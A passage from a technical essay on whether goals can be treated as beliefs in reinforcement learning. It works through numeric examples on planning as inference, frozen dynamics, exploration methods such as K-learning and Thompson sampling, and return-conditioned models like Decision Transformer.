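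Todorov's agent, described earlier, could bias a coin at this kind of cost, so the probabilities it calculated were accurate forecasts of how the coin would land. The same mathematics gives false beliefs to an agent that, like the gambler, can't control the dynamics.

This is a problem for the simplest form of the view that goals are a kind of belief, in which an agent has a single model and conditions it on the outcome it wants. The builder who was sure of having a house inferred that they would build one. But conditioning on having the house also raises the probability that building succeeds from 9 in 10 to 1. The builder would therefore start work, as the view predicts, but would pay nothing for insurance against failure.

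### Freezing the dynamics

Levine's repair is to freeze the dynamics. He considers only distributions over trajectories of the form

q(τ) = p(s₁) × the product of p(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s) over all steps

where the first-state probabilities and the dynamics are the true ones and only π can vary. He then looks for the distribution of this form that has the smallest KL divergence from the exact posterior. Since the true dynamics appear in both distributions, they cancel, which leaves

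log p(success) ≥ expected total reward − expected total KL(π ‖ action prior)

The policy that maximizes the right-hand side obeys the usual Bellman rule, with E[V(s′)] in place of log E[exp(V(s′))]. In the gamble, the risky option has weight exp(−5), or 0.0067, and the safe option has weight exp(−1), or 0.37, so the policy takes the risk 1.8% of the time. Its average reward is −1.07.

Statisticians call this type of procedure *variational inference*. They replace a posterior with the closest member of a more manageable family of distributions, usually because the exact posterior is too hard to compute. The inference is *structured* if the family preserves some of the dependencies between variables, as Levine's does by keeping the dynamics. Holding the dynamics fixed can therefore look like an ordinary approximation.

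However, the motive for the approximation is unusual, because the exact posterior for the gamble took only two lines to compute. The logarithm of the probability of success is −0.835, while the best frozen distribution gives a lower bound of −1.675. The difference of 0.840 is the KL divergence of the frozen distribution from the exact posterior. By the standards of inference, the frozen distribution is therefore a worse answer than the exact posterior. We prefer it because it leads to better decisions, a standard that comes from outside the probability calculation.

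### Which factors count as beliefs

A designer must identify the dynamics before freezing them. Exact conditioning doesn't require this, because it uses only the product of the dynamics and the exponentiated rewards. For the two outcomes of the risky action, the products are 0.5 × exp(0) and 0.5 × exp(−10). A different agent could have the same products if it believed that the risky action turns out well with probability 0.99995, didn't care which outcome occurred, and assigned a reward of −0.693 to taking the action. Its products would be 0.99995 × exp(−0.693) and 0.00005 × exp(−0.693), which equal the original two apart from rounding.

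Exact conditioning gives the same policy for both descriptions, with a 57.6% chance of taking the risk. Freezing the probabilities gives different policies: the agent takes the risk 1.8% of the time if we freeze the true probabilities, and 57.6% of the time if we freeze the second set. This is because the disaster is improbable and carries no penalty under the second description. Someone must therefore specify which part of the product is a forecast and which part is a preference.

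A defender of the first view could reply that the designer doesn't need a special category of goals and can just list what the agent controls. The gambler controls its actions but not the coin, which is a fact about its situation. But this list is the same in both descriptions, so it doesn't determine whether the disaster has a small weight because it is improbable or because it is bad.

This is the best evidence so far that the reward remains a separate part of the model, because a calculation that ignores the separation gives wrong results, and correcting it requires the separation. The argument concerns only whether goals and beliefs are separate in the formula. Someone who watched an agent take the gamble 57.6% of the time couldn't tell whether it conditions on success exactly, holds optimistic beliefs with frozen dynamics, or has accurate beliefs and values the bad outcome at only −1.386.

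Cooper's linear translation of rewards into probabilities of success shows that an agent can forecast badly and still choose well. If a reward of −10 means success has probability 0 and a reward of 0 means it has probability 1, the safe action succeeds 90% of the time and the risky one 50%. Conditioning on success then gives the safe action a probability of 64%, so the agent's most probable action is the right one. Yet the probability that the gamble turns out well, given that the agent took it and succeeded, rises from 0.5 to 1. Conditioning therefore distorts the belief even without the exponential likelihood, which adds the preference for risk.

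### Planning as its own type of inference

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, found that researchers use "planning as inference" for several different calculations, and that none of the familiar ones is exactly planning when the dynamics are stochastic. They compare the calculations by writing each as a search for the best distribution q over trajectories. All of them maximise

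(1/λ) × [ the average under q of (log-probability of the chance events + λ × total reward) + an entropy term ]

where λ is a positive number that sets the attitude to risk. The calculations differ only in the entropy term.

A small example shows the difference between them. An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then calls heads or tails. The reward is 0 for a correct call and −1 for a wrong one. In the table, H is entropy, N is the number of actions, and the sums run over time steps. "MAP" stands for *maximum a posteriori*, the most probable value after conditioning. λ is 1 in the last column.

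| Type of inference | What it evaluates | Entropy term | Coin example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | All trajectories added together | H(s₁) + sum of H(s′, a given s) | 0.313 |
| Planning | The best policy | H(s₁) + sum of H(s′ given s, a) | 0 |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed sequence of actions | H(s₁) + sum of [H(s′, a given s) − H(a)] | −0.380 |
| MAP | The single best trajectory | 0 | −0.693 |
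| Marginal with a uniform action prior | All trajectories, with actions chosen at random | H(s₁) + sum of [H(s′, a given s) − log N] | −0.380 |

The true value is 0, since an agent that has seen the coin can always call it correctly. Marginal MAP requires the call to be fixed before the coin lands. MAP counts only one outcome of the toss, so the improbability of that outcome lowers its estimate.

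Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that the order holds in general. MAP inference never exceeds marginal MAP, because a single trajectory is only part of what a sequence of actions can lead to. Marginal inference with a uniform prior never exceeds marginal MAP either, because random actions do no better on average than the best sequence. Marginal MAP never exceeds planning, because a policy can always be a fixed sequence of actions that doesn't depend on observations, and planning never exceeds plain marginal inference. Marginal MAP is therefore the closest to planning from below of the common types, but it is the hardest to compute. Even in an ordinary Markov decision process, it has no efficient exact method, whereas planning inference needs only one pass backwards through the time steps and one forwards.

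Using the planning entropy doesn't by itself stop the agent from favoring risk. It ranks policies by (1/λ) log E[exp(λ × total reward)], where λ is the risk parameter. With λ equal to 1, the gamble still scores −0.693 against −1 for the safe action. The agent now gambles every time because nothing rewards it for varying its choices. Lowering λ below about 0.69 makes the safe action score higher, and as λ approaches 0, the gamble's score approaches its expected reward of −5.

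In an appendix, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show why, by rewriting the objective as

expected total reward under q − (1/λ) × KL(q's chance events ‖ the true ones)

The penalty for q's dynamics diverging from the true dynamics is thus 1/λ per unit of divergence. As λ approaches 0, the penalty becomes infinite and q has to use the true dynamics. With an entropy bonus for the policy added, the limit is exactly Levine's objective with frozen dynamics. This answers the complaint that freezing the dynamics is arbitrary, because maximising expected reward requires an infinite penalty.

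Their analysis also explains the table of temperatures. In general, an agent can have separate parameters for the randomness of its policy and its attitude to risk. Exact conditioning ties them together by setting the temperature to 1/λ. An agent with a low temperature then acts decisively, but it also incurs little penalty for assuming lucky outcomes. Freezing the dynamics separates the two parameters, so a decisive agent can also be neutral about risk.

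Planning may be a type of inference, as Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude, but the new formulation still depends on knowing which terms are rewards. The parameter λ multiplies the reward but not the log-probabilities of the dynamics. If we gave the procedure the second description of the gambler, with optimistic beliefs and a dislike of gambling, it would recommend taking the risk at every value of λ.

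### What the experiments test

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues adapted *belief propagation* to use planning inference on large problems. Belief propagation is an algorithm that passes messages between neighbouring variables in a model until their estimates settle. The adapted version, *value belief propagation*, gives approximate results when states have so many linked parts that their combinations can't all be listed.

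The experiments used 5,000 small, randomly generated problems with four time steps, a reward of 1 for ending in a particular state, and varying degrees of randomness in the dynamics. When the dynamics were highly random, value belief propagation estimated the best attainable value and chose the next action better than every other type of inference tested, including those computed exactly. Exact MAP and marginal MAP did better when the dynamics were nearly deterministic, because the type of inference then matters less than the quality of the approximation.

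However, these problems don't test risk preference, because when the total reward can only be 0 or 1, every value of λ ranks policies by their probability of success. The advantage must come from something else, and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues attribute marginal MAP's weakness to its inability to react to events.

Another problem isolates this weakness. An agent has to be at a goal location on the last of seven time steps. It can reach the goal in one move, but the right move depends on where it is, and chance may move it beforehand. The agent can also turn down a dial, which makes any move more likely to end at the goal but cuts the reward from 1 to 0.33. An agent using value belief propagation left the dial alone, waited, and jumped to the goal at the last moment for a reward of 1. One using a planner based on marginal MAP used its first five actions to turn the dial down and got 0.33.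 A perfect MAP planner would average about 0.13. The wrong type of inference can therefore also make an agent too cautious, if it ignores the agent's ability to respond to what happens later.

The methods performed more similarly on six sets of tasks from a 2011 planning competition. On four sets, which were almost deterministic (randomness below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1), value belief propagation roughly matched the best existing methods. On the other two, with randomness of 0.18 and 0.23, it clearly outperformed the marginal MAP planner. None of the competition tasks was as random as the synthetic problems in which it beat every other method, so the evidence for its practical benefit in very random environments comes mainly from small artificial examples.

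An earlier study on the same six sets, Wu and Khardon's *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces* (2022), gives some evidence of what happens when an algorithm can adjust its beliefs about states. It distinguishes backward methods, which condition on success and infer the actions, from forward methods, which adjust the actions to make success more probable. Both select the same sequence of actions when the calculation is exact and the prior over action sequences is uniform, but the forward method did better when the calculation was approximated with belief propagation.

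Wu and Khardon also tried *mean-field* inference, which treats all variables as independent. It did worse than forward belief propagation in every set of tasks, whichever direction it used. In one problem they examined closely, most of the improvement in its objective came from changing the beliefs about states. A restricted version, which kept the probability of every state variable at 0.5, chose better actions in two of the sets, though not in all. This shows that an algorithm can improve its fit to the assumption of success by changing its beliefs about the world, without finding better actions. It doesn't directly demonstrate optimism, since Wu and Khardon attribute the poor performance to the method's flexibility and its tendency to get stuck in poor solutions.

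### The correction in active inference

Active inference faces the same problem because it also puts the wanted outcomes into the model. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, call this problem optimistic inference. They aim to derive planning from the same principle that active inference uses for perception, minimising *variational free energy*, a measure of how far the agent's beliefs are from its model. They add a preference prior and several *epistemic priors*, which favour plans that are informative or keep more future states open. Minimising the free energy of this enlarged model produces the expected free energy that active inference uses to score plans, plus a penalty for changing beliefs.

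Unlike ordinary priors, these epistemic priors each depend on the distribution the agent is still trying to compute, so the agent can't write them down before it starts. In *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025) proposed addressing this by turning the priors into entropy terms and adding active inference to the table of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. They presented the result as combining a planning term with an information-seeking one. The work was theoretical, and they acknowledged that they didn't yet know what some components of their message-passing scheme did.

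In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) later found that the epistemic terms alone don't turn inference into proper planning. The agent can still count on favourable events that its policy cannot bring about. They therefore add the planning correction of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, which is the entropy of the policy in each state, and keep the epistemic terms as a second correction.

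They tested the corrections in three grid worlds with hidden features. In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes that it can detect only unreliably from a distance. In RockSample, it can check whether rocks are valuable before collecting them. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among pits and a monster. The table gives averages over 1,000 episodes.

| Objective | Frozen Lake: success | RockSample: reward | Wumpus World: success |
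|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and a term for uncertain dynamics | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Planning correction and all epistemic terms | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The planning correction alone helps only a little, and the difference in Frozen Lake is within the margin of error. Most of the gain comes from the epistemic terms, which place value on information. In RockSample, only the agent with all the terms checked any rocks, while the others walked straight to the exit for a reward of 1. But no agent had the epistemic terms without the planning correction, so the results don't show how much worse the full agent would do if it could still assume good luck when planning.

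Nuijten and colleagues say the planning correction makes the objective equivalent to maximising expected reward. That is true if the inferred dynamics match the real ones. If the inferred dynamics can still vary, with a penalty of 1 per unit of divergence, the corrected agent takes the gamble every time, as it did under planning inference with λ equal to 1. Correcting for the policy's entropy and holding the dynamics fixed are separate changes, and a risk-neutral agent needs the second.

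The choices that Nuijten and colleagues say a modeller has to make are the most relevant part for the dispute about goals and beliefs. The modeller first specifies the probabilistic model, then decides whether the agent controls, infers or observes each variable, and finally selects the entropy correction. The strong claim that goals are simply beliefs would lead us to expect the probabilities alone to determine what the agent does. Here they don't, although active inference can still call its preferences priors.

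### Bending a model on purpose

An engineer may sometimes want a learned model to be optimistic. This is safe if the planner subtracts the cost of the optimism from its estimate. If R is a reward that is never negative, p is the true distribution of outcomes and q is the model's distribution, then

log E_p[R] = the maximum over q of { E_q[log R] − KL(q ‖ p) }

Adding 10 to every reward in the gamble makes the safe action worth 9 and the risky one worth 10 or 0. The best q for the risky action puts all the probability on the good outcome. The risky action then scores log 10 minus a penalty of log 2 for the distortion, which is log 5, while the safe action scores log 9. The agent therefore still declines the gamble, even though it plans with a model in which the good outcome is certain, because the penalty corrects exactly for the optimism.

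A model distorted in this way can be useful in training, because simulations drawn from it contain more of the rare events on which success depends. The right-hand side is below the true value for any q except the best one, so the engineer can adjust the policy and the model together to raise it without ever overestimating that value. But the penalty compares q with p, so the engineer needs the true dynamics, or data from which to estimate the difference. Such an agent has an optimistic model for planning and a separate source of information about what really happens. If it kept only the optimistic model and dropped the penalty, it would again overestimate its chance of good luck.

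Planners also use a form of deliberate optimism called *determinisation in hindsight*. A program draws all the future chance events in advance, finds the best plan for each draw as if the agent could foresee it, and averages the results. In the gamble, an agent with such foresight would take the risk only when it was going to pay off, for an average of −0.5, whereas no real policy does better than −1. The method lets planners apply fast deterministic algorithms to uncertain problems, and because the error is always upward, the estimate serves as an upper limit on what any policy could achieve. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues showed that one can bound this estimate from above without sampling, and that their own limit is at least as tight when λ is 1.

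### Worlds without chance

Someone who wants to treat rewards exactly like evidence can reply that the problem disappears in a deterministic world. If an action has only one possible result, that result has probability 1 both before and after conditioning. Planning, MAP and marginal MAP then give the same value, and Levine's exact and frozen calculations give the same policy. The distinction may hardly matter for a chess program that plans against a fully predictable opponent, or for the four nearly deterministic sets of competition tasks.

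The reply is correct about the dynamics, but it limits the claim that goals are beliefs to a special case. It also requires the agent to know its starting state. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues include a known starting state in their definition of deterministic dynamics, and Levine holds the probabilities of the first state fixed along with the rest. Suppose someone tossed the gambler's coin yesterday and hid it under a cup. The dynamics are now deterministic, because the result of the risky action depends only on which way up the coin already is. Before it acts, the agent should be 50% sure that the coin favours the gamble. If it conditions on its own success, it becomes 79% sure without looking under the cup.

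## Does reward act as evidence when the world is unknown?

When an agent can act repeatedly, a coin hidden under a cup differs from a coin still to be tossed. Suppose a gambler chooses a hundred times between a safe action, worth −1, and a risky one, worth 0 or −10. If someone tosses a new coin for each gamble, the risky action is worth −5 on average, so the gambler should always play safe, for a total of −100. If one hidden coin decides all hundred gambles, the gambler should take the risk once to find out how the coin landed. Half the time the reward is 0, and the gambler keeps choosing the risky action for a total of 0. Otherwise the gambler loses 10 and plays safe for the other 99 rounds, for a total of −109. The average total is −54.5.

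Statisticians call uncertainty about future tosses *aleatoric*, because it comes from chance within a known world. Uncertainty about the hidden coin is *epistemic*, because it comes from not knowing which world one is in. Data can remove only epistemic uncertainty, and this gives information its value. Before a single gamble, looking under the cup would improve the gambler's average from −1 to −0.5, so the look is worth up to 0.5.

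The agents in the earlier derivations knew their dynamics and rewards, so their only uncertainty came from chance. A reinforcement-learning agent usually starts without this knowledge and has to balance *exploration*, trying actions to learn about them, against *exploitation*, using what it already knows.

### One unknown action

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that standard control as inference ignores the value of learning about an unknown world. Its example is a *bandit*, a problem with a single state in which an agent repeatedly picks from the same actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2 in one possible world and −2 in another, and the agent considers the two worlds equally likely. Every other action gives slightly less than 1. Trying action 2 once reveals which world the agent is in.

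With more than three rounds to play, the agent should try action 2 at once. If it gives 2, the agent keeps choosing it. If it gives −2, the agent loses 3 compared with taking action 1, and switches to action 1 for every later round. Over 100 rounds this plan earns 148.5 on average, while always taking action 1 earns 100. The plan's *regret*, the shortfall from what an agent that knew the world would earn, averages 1.5.

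In the standard approach, as O'Donoghue and colleagues describe it, the agent estimates each action's average reward and weights the action by exp(average reward/temperature). The estimated average for action 2 is 0. With ten actions, eight of which pay 0.999, the agent tries action 2 in 3.9% of rounds at a temperature of 1, and about once in 1,330 rounds at a temperature of 0.2. Adding more actions that pay 0.999 makes the agent even less likely to try it. Even at the best temperature, which is so high that the agent picks at random, regret grows in proportion to the number of actions.

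The weight depends only on the average reward, so action 2 gets the same weight as an action that is certain to give a reward of 0. Yet trying action 2, unlike the other action, could improve every later choice.

A defender of control as inference can reply that the designer left the agent's beliefs out of the state. If the state includes them, trying action 2 leads to a state of knowledge from which higher rewards follow, and the usual Bellman rule counts those rewards. Researchers call this enlarged problem a *Bayes-adaptive* Markov decision process. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) says that its solutions trade off exploration and exploitation optimally but are intractable in all but the smallest environments. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept the point, and say that reinforcement learning was in this sense an inference problem all along. Their criticism therefore applies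 to the common shortcut of putting estimated averages into the likelihood. In the enlarged problem, the value of information comes from how the agent's beliefs change, not from the exponential of the reward.

### Optimism about the unknown

O'Donoghue and colleagues propose a fix called *K-learning*, which reverses the order of two operations. The agent first takes the exponential of the value an action would have in each possible world, then averages over the worlds according to its beliefs. At a temperature of 1, action 2 gets a weight of ½exp(2) + ½exp(−2), or 3.76, which is higher than the 2.72 for action 1.

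| Temperature | Exponential of the average: tries action 2 | Average of the exponentials: tries action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 13.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.08% | 89.2% |

Averaging exponentials is what made the gambler reckless when outcomes depended on chance. K-learning applies it only to ignorance and averages over chance in the usual way. In larger problems, it approximates the calculation by adding a bonus to the estimated reward:

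bonus = σ² / (2 × temperature × n)

Here σ is a constant that reflects the agent's initial uncertainty, and n is the number of times it has taken the action in that state. The bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience. Optimism about an unknown fact therefore corrects itself after some unrewarding tries, but an agent that was optimistic about fresh coin tosses would repeat the same mistake forever. The designer has to know which uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and which comes from chance, and *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* points out that a Bayesian method does not automatically separate the two.

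*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, also uses the agent's beliefs to explore. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one world at random according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for that world. In the bandit, it tries action 2 with probability one half in each round until it has learned the answer. Its average regret is 2, compared with at most 2.2 for K-learning and 1.5 for the best possible plan. Theorists are still working out how well the method performs in general. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier work had only conjectured that Thompson sampling's worst-case regret is as low as any algorithm's.

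O'Donoghue and colleagues tested the three approaches on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent starts at the top left and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner. An agent that moves at random on a grid of 20 by 20 cells reaches that corner about once in a million episodes. As the grid grew, *soft Q-learning*, the standard control-as-inference algorithm, soon took too long to learn to solve it. K-learning and Thompson sampling performed well on large grids. The same pattern appeared when small neural networks replaced the tables of values.

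On a wider set of benchmark tasks, soft Q-learning did much worse where efficient exploration mattered. It also did worse on some basic tasks, which O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute to a temperature they had tuned for DeepSea. They acknowledge that such algorithms can perform extremely well where exploration is not the main difficulty. DeepSea is designed to punish random exploration, so the results show that the failure can happen but not how often it matters in practice.

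Later papers combine optimality variables with ignorance in other ways. *EUBRL* (2025) adds a second yes-or-no variable for uncertainty. When the agent is unsure about an action, it mainly tries to reduce its uncertainty, which counts as a reward in itself. As it becomes confident, it mainly pursues the ordinary reward. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) considers a bandit whose hidden payoffs change over time. Conditioning on future success gives more weight to options that might be in a good hidden state, so the agent explores without a separate bonus. The agent can also score each option separately, although the optimal solution depends on the joint state of all of them.

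### The probability of being on the optimal path

K-learning still uses the exponential as a stand-in for the probability that an action is optimal. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) defines that probability directly. Every fully specified world has an optimal policy, but the agent doesn't know which world it is in. The paper therefore uses the probability, given the agent's data, that the optimal policy for the true world would reach state s and take action a there. The agent tries to infer what is optimal, rather than assuming that optimality has occurred.

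The requirement that the optimal policy would reach the state is essential. Tarbouriech and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of L states. At each state the agent can leave for a reward of 0, or take a tiny negative reward to move right. The last state gives a reward of 1 or −1, with equal probability, and the agent can find out which only by going there. The optimal policy is to go all the way if that reward is 1 and to leave at once if it is −1.

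| Rule for choosing actions | Moves right at the first state | Moves right at later states | Expected episodes to reach the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible plan | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Standard control as inference | 50% | 50% | at least on the order of 2^L |
| Probability that the action is optimal in this state | 50% | 50% | at least on the order of 2^L |
| Probability that it is optimal, given that an optimal policy reaches this state | 50% | 100% | 2 |
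| Thompson sampling | 0% or 100%, equally likely | 100% | 2 |

An agent that separately calculates the probability that moving right is optimal at each state gets 50% every time and soon leaves. No optimal policy goes partway and then leaves. If the agent conditions on having reached the second state optimally, only the world with a final reward of 1 remains possible, so it continues to the end. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling, averaged over its random draws, visits each state and action with exactly the probabilities they define.

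Computing these probabilities is intractable in most cases, so they derived an approximation called VAPOR. It looks for visit probabilities λ(s, a) that the dynamics allow and that maximise

the sum over all steps, states and actions of λ(s, a) × [expected reward + σ(s, a) × √(−2 log λ(s, a))]

where σ(s, a) measures the agent's ignorance of the reward. For the bandit, σ is 2 for action 2 and 0 for the others, and the maximum is at λ = 0.44. The agent tries action 2 in 44% of rounds, close to the true probability of 50% that it is optimal, however many mediocre actions there are. Once the agent knows what action 2 pays, σ is 0 and the randomness disappears. The temperature in standard control as inference makes an agent equally random about things it knows and things it doesn't.

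In DeepSea, VAPOR learned faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning as the grid grew. Tarbouriech and colleagues also tested a simplified version with neural networks on 57 Atari video games. It needed about half as much experience to match the best score of an otherwise identical agent, and about two thirds as much to match the best score of one with an ordinary entropy term. The simplified version uses a looser approximation and estimates ignorance from how much the predictions of several reward predictors differ, so the Atari results support the practical technique more than the exact theory.

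The probability of optimality can still fail to account for the value of information. Suppose the gambler has a single gamble and can look under the cup for 0.1. The optimal policy is to gamble immediately if the coin favours the gamble and to play safe immediately if it doesn't. Looking isn't optimal in either case, so its probability of being optimal is zero, and an agent that acts on these probabilities never looks. Yet the best plan is to look and then choose, which averages −0.6 instead of −1. O'Donoghue and colleagues limit their paper to optimistic exploration and leave information-seeking methods to future work.

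### The policy as the unknown

Tolpin infers whole policies, also without stipulating success. He averages each deterministic policy's reward over chance outcomes before taking the exponential that sets the policy's probability, so his agent is as neutral about luck as one with frozen dynamics.

Tolpin's method differs from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning when an agent can return to the same state. In one of his examples, an agent can stop for a reward of 1, or wait, which earns 0 and returns it to the same choice half the time. Under policy inference, the agent stops with probability 73%. It draws a whole policy, so if that policy waits once, it waits every time. A maximum-entropy agent stops with probability 55%, because it gains entropy from each further choice.

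Tolpin compared an approximate version of policy inference with soft actor-critic, a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm. In grid worlds, soft actor-critic sometimes steered into the walls to increase its entropy, and policy inference largely avoided this. In blackjack, policy inference lost 0.19 per game and soft actor-critic 0.32, while the optimal policy loses 0.06. But soft actor-critic lost only 0.08 when its entropy weight was divided by a hundred, and policy inference lost 0.12 when the rewards were multiplied by a hundred. In a driving task with possible flat tyres, policy inference succeeded in 47% of runs on the first problem and soft actor-critic in 58%. Dividing the rewards by five raised the success of policy inference to 57%. Smaller rewards should make a posterior less decisive, so policy inference probably improved because a less sharply peaked distribution is easier to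 approximate. He uses these comparisons to show how the objectives differ, and does not claim that his method earns more reward.

He calls the spread of his posterior epistemic uncertainty about optimal behaviour, but he assumes a fixed model of the environment and says the spread represents uncertainty about the agent's preferences. An agent that knows one action gives a reward of 0 and another gives −1 still takes the worse one 27% of the time, and no data would change this. In a single round of the bandit, averaging over the two worlds gives action 2 an expected reward of 0, and the agent tries it 3.9% of the time, as in the standard approach. Over 100 rounds, policy inference would favour exploration only if the policies could respond to earlier rewards. In that case, the policy of trying action 2 once and then adapting would be exp(48.5) times as probable as always taking action 1. As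 in the Bayes-adaptive problem, the value of information comes from including the agent's knowledge in the state.

### Observed rewards and stipulated success

In the bandit, a reward of 2 from action 2 has probability 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so an agent that receives it learns which world it is in. The reward acts as evidence here because the agent has observed it. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) uses a likelihood of this kind for observed rewards to update beliefs about the value of each action. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) uses such a posterior to compute the probability that a given policy is optimal.

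The optimality likelihood gives the two worlds weights of exp(2) and exp(−2) before the agent has observed anything. If the agent used these weights to update its beliefs, merely deciding on action 2 would make it 98% sure that action 2 gives a reward of 2. The repairs avoid this by separating the agent's beliefs about the world from its score for success. K-learning averages the exponentials over beliefs that come from data, and uses the result only to choose actions. In the chain, an agent at the second state moves on as if the final reward were certain to be 1, but it still gives that outcome a probability of 50% because it hasn't seen anything relevant.

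Someone who considers goals a kind of belief can reply that all these methods are still Bayesian inference. This is correct for the methods that learn from data, and it answers part of the earlier complaint about an observation that nobody makes. Tarbouriech and colleagues define whether an action is optimal as an unknown fact about the world. After a reward of −2, the probability that action 2 is optimal falls to zero, as it should for an ordinary belief.

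However, beliefs about which action is optimal don't determine which action to take. Starting from the same posterior, Thompson sampling picks actions in proportion to their probability of being optimal, while the best plan for the bandit tries action 2 immediately. Tarbouriech and colleagues likewise choose their approximation both for how closely it matches the true distribution and for how well it performs in the control problem.

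Also, the definition of "optimal" already includes the goal. A second agent might want to receive as little reward as possible. It starts with the same beliefs about the two worlds as the first agent, and it also has reason to try action 2, because that action is best for this agent if its reward is −2. If both agents try it and receive −2, they will agree completely about the reward for every action, but the first will never take action 2 again and the second always will. They have the same prior and data, so only a separate term for the goal can account for the difference.

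## Policies made by predicting actions given success

A *return-conditioned* model predicts how the agents in its training records acted, given the return (the total reward of an episode) they went on to receive. The separate term for the goal is the return in the model's input, a number that the user chooses.

### The goal as an input

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) lists *upside-down reinforcement learning*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2019, among the early examples. The best-known version is *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which applied the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to records of earlier behaviour. Each record is a sequence of states, actions and *returns-to-go*, where the return-to-go at a step is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the episode (*A Minimalist Prompt for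 Zero-Shot Policy Learning*, 2024). During training, the return-to-go is known because the episode is already over, and the network learns to predict each action from what precedes it. When the model has to act, the future return is unknown, so the user enters a desired return and the agent takes the actions that the model predicts. Each reward received is then subtracted from the desired return.

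Chen and colleagues reported that their model "simply outputs the optimal actions" without estimating values, and that it matched or beat the leading methods on Atari games and other benchmarks. According to *DT-JEPA* (2026), later variants instead condition on future states, example trajectories or learned descriptions of the task.

The goal is separate in the formula, since a user can change the return-to-go without changing the network. Knowledge of the world isn't separate, because the network learns the probability of an action given a state and a return, which already combines the dynamics with the habits of whoever produced the records. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* notes that such an agent has no reward function, and that one can't necessarily query it for the probability that it will reach its goal.

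### Lucky records

Conditioning a model on a higher return can lower its average return when outcomes depend on chance, although *Spiking Decision Transformers* (2025) says that a higher return-to-go encourages the model to seek more rewarding actions. Suppose a model learns from many agents who chose at random between the gambler's two options, a safe −1 and an even chance of 0 or −10. Only the risky action returns 0, so a model conditioned on a return of 0 will always gamble, for an average of −5. A model conditioned on −1 will always play safe and get −1.

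*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action always returns 1, while one of the gambles returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the records contain all actions equally often, a third of the episodes that returned 1 came from this gamble. A model conditioned on a return of 1 therefore chooses the gamble a third of the time, and its average return is −0.17. More data would not help, because the model already predicts the records correctly. Conditioning on a return of 1 leaves out the episodes in which the gamble failed, which produces the same optimism as conditioning on success did in the earlier gamble.

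Paster and colleagues proved that such a model can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that an episode reached it does not change the probabilities of the environment's responses to the agent's actions. Their method, ESPER, learns conditions with this property. One network sorts episodes into clusters, and another predicts the next state with the help of the cluster labels. The first network learns to make its labels useless for this prediction, so that they describe what the agent did and not how lucky it was. The policy then learns from the average return of each cluster instead of the return of each episode. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 0.99 in Connect Four against a randomised opponent and 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048, while ordinary return conditioning scored 0.80 and 0.57. ESPER uses data to separate the agent's choices from luck, which Levine did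 by fixing the dynamics, and both methods need a separate model of the environment.

Russo attributes the problem to how success is defined, not to conditioning on it. Under Cooper's linear rule, returns lie between 0 and 1, and a designer labels each episode a success with probability equal to its return. Copying the successful agents' actions then never lowers the average return, even when chance affects the results. The selected episodes are still lucky in ways the new policy can't reproduce, but actions with better average results are more common among them than among all episodes.

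Designers often instead count an episode as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. Russo tests this on 100 options, of which 99 average 0.5 but vary widely and one reliably gives about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds work better than the linear rule because they favor the reliable option more strongly. Very high thresholds make the policy worse than random choice because they favor options that occasionally give extremely high results.

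The linear rule is safe but can be very slow, and when it fails, it does so by hardly changing the policy. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the records contain both equally often, conditioning on success gives them probabilities of 49.5% and 50.5%. The overall success rate then rises from 50% to 50.005%. Russo proves that the relative improvement at each state exactly equals both the size of the policy change, measured by χ² divergence, and the squared relative spread of the actions' success rates.

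### Predicting one's own later choices

A different problem arises even in a world without chance. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, call it *predictor-policy incoherence*. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, illustrate it with a mountain race. A runner can go over a ridge or through a forest, and each trail forks once. On the ridge, one branch leads to certain success and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches succeed with probability 3/4. (That probability belongs to the reward, while the movements themselves are deterministic.)

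Suppose the predictor has learned from runners who chose at random at every fork. They succeeded half the time on the ridge and three quarters of the time in the forest. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a successful runner took the ridge is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 40%

and the probability of the forest is 60%. An agent that acts on this prediction takes the ridge 40% of the time. When it reaches the fork on the ridge, however, it conditions on success again. Every successful runner on the ridge took the good branch, so the agent takes it too. Under the agent's own later choices, the ridge succeeds with certainty and the forest three times in four, yet the agent prefers the forest.

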